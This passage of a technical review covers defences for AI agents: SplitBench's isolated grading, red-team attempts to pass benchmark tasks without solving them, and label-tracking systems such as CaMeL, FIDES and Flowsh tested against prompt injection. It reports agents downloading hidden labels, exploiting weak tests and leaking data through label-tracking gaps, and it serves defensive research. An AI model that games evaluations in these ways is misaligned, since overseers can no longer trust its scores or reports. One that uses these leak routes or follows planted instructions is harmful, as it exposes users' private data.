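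The design assumes that the candidate may take over the whole evaluation environment, including the adapter. If the candidate forges a message that all the tests passed, the Oracle still checks for "ace". The candidate receives the test expressions because it has to process them, but it cannot send them to anyone before SplitBench destroys the environment.

Only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret. The hidden data consists of the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs. The seed is a number that the operator chooses for each run. Some tests use it to draw random inputs, and an agent that knew the seed could work out those inputs in advance. The adapters, the Oracle's code and SplitBench itself can be public.

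### Converting and attacking real tasks

Houlamy and colleagues had coding agents convert two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE (a set of long programming tasks). The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Most of the other 22 tasks either set a speed target or required something that files cannot contain, such as a running service.

To check that the converted tasks still graded work the same way, the researchers had two other agents attempt them and graded each attempt with both SplitBench and the benchmark's native grader. The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 attempts, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile, which affected only the native grader. In another five, the native grader had counted crashed tests as passed. The comparison left out seven attempts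 that SplitBench wrongly rejected without grading because of an error in two conversions. If all seven count as disagreements, agreement falls to 98.2%.

The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. With limited knowledge, the model had a description of SplitBench. With full knowledge, it could also read the task's adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the hidden data. The table leaves out the 53 of 360 attempts that the model's own safeguards stopped.

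| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attacks used weaknesses in the original tests. One task asked the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file. The attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million. Another task tested the contents of two files, and the attacker copied both from a folder left in the container image. SplitBench had kept the expected contents with the Oracle but could not detect the other copy in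 the image.

The conversion of a chess task leaked its answer because a comment in the Oracle's code stated the expected move, and the attacker with full knowledge read it. The design treats that code as public, so it should not have contained the answer. A reviewing agent had approved the conversion. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion unless the benchmark also runs an attack campaign like theirs.

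The attacker's success rate rose from 16% to 25% when it could read the grading code, which seems to have helped it find weak tests. The two groups are not fully comparable, however, because the safeguards stopped more attempts when the attacker knew less. Keeping the code private might delay some attacks, but the tests would still be weak.

The 168 attempts revealed no flaws in SplitBench itself, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attacks is still about 1.8%, and only for one model making one attempt per task. The researchers also forbade the attacker to escape its container, attack the network controls or raise its privileges, so the experiment assumed that the isolation worked. They admitted a converted task only once it rejected every attack written for it during conversion. SplitBench accepted none of these 429 attacks and the native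 graders accepted 230, but because of that admission rule, the difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What removal cannot do

Removing data from an environment leaves every public copy in place. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to match telecom records referring to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required format. The agent passed all ten tests, although the grader ran in isolation and worked correctly. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same score. Terminal-Bench's maintainers say in their *leaderboard integrity update* that agents exploiting a loophole most often find solutions on the internet. They now score such runs as zero and require a full transcript of every passing run.

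Blocking particular websites is a weak remedy, because other sites may have copies. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses, but Jain reports that one agent found hidden tests and the official fix on a mirror of SWE-bench. Allowing only the connections the task needs is safer. Dan and colleagues let the agent's environment contact only the model. They also turn off web tools that run outside that environment, where its network rules would not apply.

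A model may also have memorised the data. Cuadron and Gupta gave models the first 40% of each passage from the developers' patches and asked them to complete it. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the passages almost word for word, compared with 4.9% for Opus 4.8. None of the models recalled the benchmark's passages better than other old code from the same projects, so they had probably learned the projects' code in general. Some matches may have been good guesses. Memorisation matters less for a company's payroll, which is not normally in a model's training data.

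An agent can also get around isolation through services it is allowed to use. A list of permitted addresses controls where the agent connects but not what it does there, as OpenAI found when its agents passed messages through a package service. SplitBench has the same weakness for any website a task allows. It places tighter restrictions on the model provider's service, which may also offer file storage and web search. By default, SplitBench forwards only requests for the model's output, so the agent cannot leave files there for a later run. Checking individual requests to other websites would also help, but the network proxy would have to decrypt the traffic.

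Finally, the data can't be removed when the task requires it. Jain points out that some evaluations test how well agents use a real project's history, so deleting that history would defeat their purpose. SplitBench has a small version of this problem because the candidate needs the test inputs. It lets the inputs in, allows out only a short report and any output files the task declares, and destroys the environment afterwards. But an office assistant that has read a payroll usually has to send emails, edit shared files and look things up online, so its defender has to control where the salaries can go.

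## Tests of agents that track data labels

An assistant that must read salaries and send email needs a check on where the salaries go. Since 2025, researchers have built several agents that label data as it arrives and check the labels before consequential actions. Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with 97 tasks in four settings: a workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark also includes 36 prompt-injection attacks, so researchers can measure utility (the share of tasks the agent completes) separately from security (how often the attacks succeed).

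### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the data that the tools return. A quarantined model processes that data but cannot call tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole task as a Python program, and an interpreter outside both models runs it.

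*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find meeting notes in Google Drive and send a summary to a particular employee. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the result. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, so the summary inherits the restrictions on the notes. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks that the employee is a permitted reader. A sentence planted in the notes could spoil the summary, but it could not add a second email, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the notes.

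The drawback is that the data can only select among branches that the program already contains. Some ordinary requests also need untrusted data to decide something important. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) mentions a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. A policy against paying recipients named by untrusted sources blocks this payment, even if the website is honest.

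CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that it raises a variable's label only on the branch that actually runs, so Fenton's old program still defeats it. Using two branches in a row, a program can arrange to email an outsider only if a bank balance exceeds some threshold, and the interpreter treats the email as harmless. The loop that reruns failed programs also leaks. Whether the policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, but the loop is outside the interpreter and nothing tracks that bit. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal the whole secret.

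To exploit these gaps, someone has to write a program that leaks the data, which is hard for an attacker whose text the planning model never reads. The gaps are more serious if the planning model itself is working towards something the policy forbids.

### FIDES: variables that the agent may open

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, as ordinary agents do. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with that of the agent's context. If adding the data would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

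The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable with the combined label. If the model reads the variable itself, the context takes on the label, and the policy may block some later actions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues describe these steps:

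1. The agent fetches the emails and receives variable names in place of their contents.
2. It asks the isolated model whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. It opens that answer and learns that the answer is "yes".
4. It asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It passes that variable, unopened, to the calendar tool.

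The answer in step 3 comes from untrusted emails, so a strict policy would block step 5. But FIDES can include an answer's type in the answer's label, and a policy can allow an exception for yes-or-no answers because one bit is unlikely to carry a harmful instruction.

FIDES hides data from the model in variables, but it also gives the model each variable's name and a tool for opening it. The protection comes from checking what the agent does afterwards, and it works just as well if the agent opens every variable at once.

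FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or derives, but not information revealed by the agent's choice of tools. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls may therefore still learn something about a confidential file. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit because full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had called a tool that might read confidential data.

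### Tasks completed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without label checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed using GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
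| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, the ordinary agent could hardly do any of the Slack tasks, because the first untrusted message it read restricted everything it did afterward. FIDES completed more than twice as many by leaving such messages in variables. Its advantage averaged about 8 percentage points over the four settings and was about twice as large with o1, a model better at reasoning. The exception was Travel, where most tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

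Hidden data can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but the transaction's description was hidden in a variable. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and no policy forbade it.

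Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. With label checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With checks on, it completed 18 with each model. The confidence intervals are more than 20 points wide in both conditions, but the drop is similar to those in other tests. They also cite results for the typed-language system of Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, which completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

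### Attacks stopped on AgentDojo

Without checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against Costa and colleagues' ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. (These counts leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly, such as attacks it counted as successful although the policy had blocked the tool call.)

So the checks alone were enough for security, and the variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks. Hiding data in variables without checks still allowed 21 attacks, because the agent could open a variable and continue as before. A third design allowed no attacks even without checks. Its model had the name of each variable but no tool for reading the contents, which makes the design a form of access control.

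These zeros depend on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but it means no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted.

In the reruns of CaMeL, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with checks on. Most of the security therefore came from writing the plan first. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Two of the five successes came from a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools the program called.

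On these figures, CaMeL's label checks seem to give up a lot of usefulness for little security, since they stopped five attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They are more worthwhile when the data would help the agent with its own task. Keeping the planning model away from the data prevents planted text from adding steps to the program, but it does not prevent the planning model from writing those steps itself. Only a label check will stop a program that opens a file of test answers and submits the contents.

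### Planning that needs fewer approvals

When a check fails, the agent can ask the user for approval, or it can look for a permitted route, which Zhou and Zhang call controlled continuation. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, takes the second approach. It has access to the policies and its own context label. Before opening a variable, it must also call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the tool calls it intends to make next. This makes it less likely to open a variable unnecessarily and lose the ability to send an email.

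Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made label checks look worse than they are. Those studies required agents with label checks to finish without any approvals, then compared them with unprotected agents that, in real products, would ask before every consequential action. The researchers therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions, 35.5% for the same agent with label checks, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

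With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. The count covers only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing tasks, but the completion rates were close (73.2% and 75.7%). The study assumed that the user approves every request in a completed task.

Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, and none of the attacks succeeded. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading what other users had written. A task that depends on the contents of a page would be harder.

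A policy's correctness also matters more when an agent plans around it. Prudentia looks for routes that the checks permit, so if a check has a gap, the agent may use it while still passing every check. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planning model is trustworthy, so their tests don't cover this case.

### Flowsh: labels for an agent with a shell

CaMeL and FIDES suit tools whose effects are known in advance, such as sending an email. A shell command is harder to label because it can run a script that opens any number of files and contacts any number of servers. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, therefore monitors what the command does instead of predicting its effects.

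Each command runs in a sandbox. A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command opens, including files opened by any program it starts. Flowsh then gives the command one label, which is the join of these labels:

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted.

Whatever the command prints takes this label, and so does every file it writes.

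A command's writes first go to a temporary layer that only that command can read. When the command ends, Flowsh compares the command's label with the policy for each changed file. If the policy allows every change, Flowsh applies them all. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject the changes together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.

Network requests cannot wait this way because nobody can take back data that a server has received. All traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each request before forwarding it. If the policy forbids a request, the proxy returns an error and the agent can ask the user to approve a second attempt.

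Flowsh stores each label in the record that Linux keeps for a file regardless of its name. A second path to the file, such as a link, therefore leads to the same label, which persists across sessions. Commands in the sandbox cannot change the label. Storing labels this way avoids a weakness of Docker's permission rules for ignored files, which can miss a file if the agent writes its path differently.

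In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to compare a private project with related work on the web. One of the downloaded papers contains an instruction to install a program that would overwrite protected files and send the private design document to an attacker. A sandbox that allows everything lets this happen, and one that blocks untrusted websites also prevents the research. Flowsh lets the agent download the papers and read the design document, and asks the user only about installing and running the program.

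Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and programming tasks of their own, which they call knowledge tasks, and on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They ran each task three times using GPT-6.2 Sol. A simulated user answered every request for approval correctly.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
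|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels without shell monitoring | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The lax sandbox required 5.8 times as many approvals as Flowsh per completed knowledge task, and 22.5 times as many on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh's completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. The lax sandbox in this comparison required approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file, so Flowsh would reduce approvals less in a product that already lets harmless commands run without approval.

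Kim and colleagues tested attacks by planting instructions in 19 versions of the knowledge tasks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read the planted text, so the results do not depend on the model's ability to resist manipulation. With nobody to approve or refuse requests, all 51 attacks succeeded in the lax sandbox and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh.

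Without the user, however, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the knowledge tasks, compared with 94.1% for the lax sandbox. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data, as many useful office tasks do.

Flowsh also slows the agent. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox, and completed tasks took 17–34% longer.

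### What Flowsh trusts and leaves open

Flowsh relies on the agent's configuration, the user's other programs and the system software that does the monitoring. Programs outside the sandbox can change labels. The agent's built-in file and web tools also run outside it, so the harness has to apply the same labels to them. Someone must also choose the initial labels, which Kim and colleagues did separately for each knowledge task.

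Flowsh closes some channels by not supporting them. It ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, allows no direct messages between commands, and handles TCP network traffic but not UDP. Of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, 21 needed a process that kept running in the background.

Flowsh seems to have the same leak as Fenton's program. It labels the names in a folder, but the label changes only when a command changes the folder, so there is no record when a command does not add a file to the folder because of a secret.

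The exception described earlier also applied in the tests, so private data could go to any server as long as the agent had read only trusted material. The tests therefore do not show how well Flowsh would restrain an agent under goal pressure.

### Label creep

The failures all occurred because a join can only make a label more restrictive. Restrictions build up as an agent works, until the policy refuses harmless actions. This problem, called *label creep*, is the main objection to information-flow control for agents.

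A small calculation shows how quickly it happens. Suppose one agent makes m tool calls in random order, and b of them return confidential data. Its context becomes confidential at the first of these calls and stays so. The average share of calls that either return confidential data or come after such a call is

(m + 1)b / (m(b + 1)).

If an agent makes 20 calls, one confidential result puts about 53% of the calls under the restrictive label. If four of the calls (20%) return confidential data, 84% end up under it.

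Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the same process in teams of agents without using a language model. Each of more than 9,000 abstract tasks was a random network of up to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers distributed the calls among the agents, marked some as sensitive, and measured the share of all calls that ran with or introduced the restrictive label. They repeated this for different arrangements of agents, including a star, in which every message passes through a central agent, and a mesh, in which any two agents can communicate directly.

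The arrangement of the agents affected how many calls were restricted. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the star put about 5 percentage points more calls under the restrictive label than an ideal arrangement did, and the ring put about 3 points more. The mesh matched the ideal. In a star or ring, messages pass through agents that do not need them, and each of those agents picks up the label.

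Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each had its own context, but it created more connections to watch. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 connections, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190.

Even the ideal arrangement lost some calls. If a task needs confidential data early and most later steps use the result, no arrangement can keep the label off those steps. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design must be combined with some way of loosening labels.

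The simulation's measure overstates how much work would be lost, because a restrictive label does not always block an action. An agent with confidential data in its context can still write a private file or email someone permitted to read the data. The loss depends on the policy, as the travel tasks in AgentDojo showed. The simulation is better evidence of how labels spread than of how many tasks would fail.

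### Ways to reduce the loss

Gregory and colleagues also tested giving all the sensitive tools to particular agents, such as a banking agent that handles all the financial data. This reduced the loss in every arrangement. The benefit depends on what the banking agent sends back, because a useful answer about the accounts has to carry the accounts' label.

When agents that track data labels are connected, the messages between them become a weak point. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies on data. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a second agent included that text in its request to the third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an attacker. Each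 agent had followed its own rules, but the text was no longer treated as untrusted after it passed between them.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

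*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes another approach, which gives the output only the labels of inputs that influenced it. According to Costa and colleagues, the method finds a smaller set of inputs that gives a similar response, then generates the response again from that set alone. In more than 85% of cases, it improved on a baseline in which the model itself predicted the output's label.

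Regenerating the response is a safeguard because the model no longer sees the text whose label is missing. But that text may still affect the choice of what to leave out.

*GIF* (2026) instead measures a passage's influence by slightly changing the model's internal representation of the passage and observing how much the likely outputs change. This measurement could help decide whether a flow of information is large enough to need a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source.

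Any such threshold can exclude a small influence that matters. For example, a file of answers may change only one letter in a long submission, but that letter may be the answer. Testing small changes to a passage also covers only similar alternatives, whereas noninterference must hold for every possible secret.

The remaining option is to loosen a label deliberately. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can declare in advance that it will trust certain data, a step called endorsement. Endorsement raised the number of banking runs Randori completed from 30 to 36 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the check blocks this attack, but it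 also blocks the same task when nobody has tampered with the file.

Randori's label tracking has a machine-checked proof, so a reviewer can concentrate on the places where the agent loosens a label. The proof does not limit how often a careless planning model loosens labels.

Declassification, the equivalent for confidential data, is riskier for test answers than for most secrets. FIDES can let yes-or-no values past a confidentiality check because they carry so little information, but two such values are enough to reveal the answer to a question with four options. Anyone protecting a benchmark should leave that exception off, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests.

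### A label for held-out data

Nearly all of these tests have an attacker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and groups attacks on agents by who carries them out: someone outside the system, someone who can write to the agent directly, or someone with access to its internal parts. An agent that reads the answers to its own test fits none of these groups. AgentDojo, WASP and the paper's own attack cases do not test for this behavior.

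The same machinery could cover it. As an illustration, not a tested design, suppose an agent has to repair a program and the expected test results are in a file on the same disk. There are two labels, *clean* and *held-out*. Clean data may flow anywhere, and anything derived from held-out data is held-out. The submission tool, which is the sink, applies one rule:

accept the repair only if label(context) ⊔ label(repair) = clean.

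The rule includes the context because the agent's choice of what to submit could reveal something even if the files contain nothing sensitive. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, likewise combines each input's label with the label of the context in which a step runs.

| Step | What the agent does | Context afterwards | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report and edits the program | Clean | Clean |
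| 2 | Searches the disk for the failing test's name and opens the answer file | Held-out | Clean |
| 3 | Edits the program again | Held-out | Held-out |
| 4 | Encodes the answers and saves them under another name | Held-out | Held-out |
| 5 | Submits the repair | Held-out | Refused |

The tool refuses the repair even if the agent copied nothing. The encoded file in step 4 is also held-out, so the tool will refuse a submission from any later agent that reads it.

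To keep the work the agent did before it saw held-out data, the harness could save the program just before the context is first labeled held-out and submit that version. The harness would have to choose that version by a fixed rule, because an agent that had seen the answers could use them to pick the best of several earlier attempts.

As with the PHP fix, the defender would have to remove Flowsh's exception for trusted contexts, because the answer file would probably count as trusted.

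A system that tracks labels would also reject some honest repairs. Flowsh treats a file as read once a command opens it, even if the command prints nothing from it. An agent that begins by searching the whole disk would be blocked from submitting before it had learned anything. A test of this design would have to count the honest repairs it rejects as well as the copied answers it catches. The design would still miss answers taken from unlabelled copies on a public website or in the model's memory.

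If the agent doesn't need the answers for any part of its job, keeping them out of the environment is simpler, as SplitBench does. The label is useful when the agent has a legitimate use for the answers, such as writing the report that compares its own PHP repair with the official one. A second sink could accept held-out data and deliver the report to a human reviewer, while the submission tool still rejected that data.
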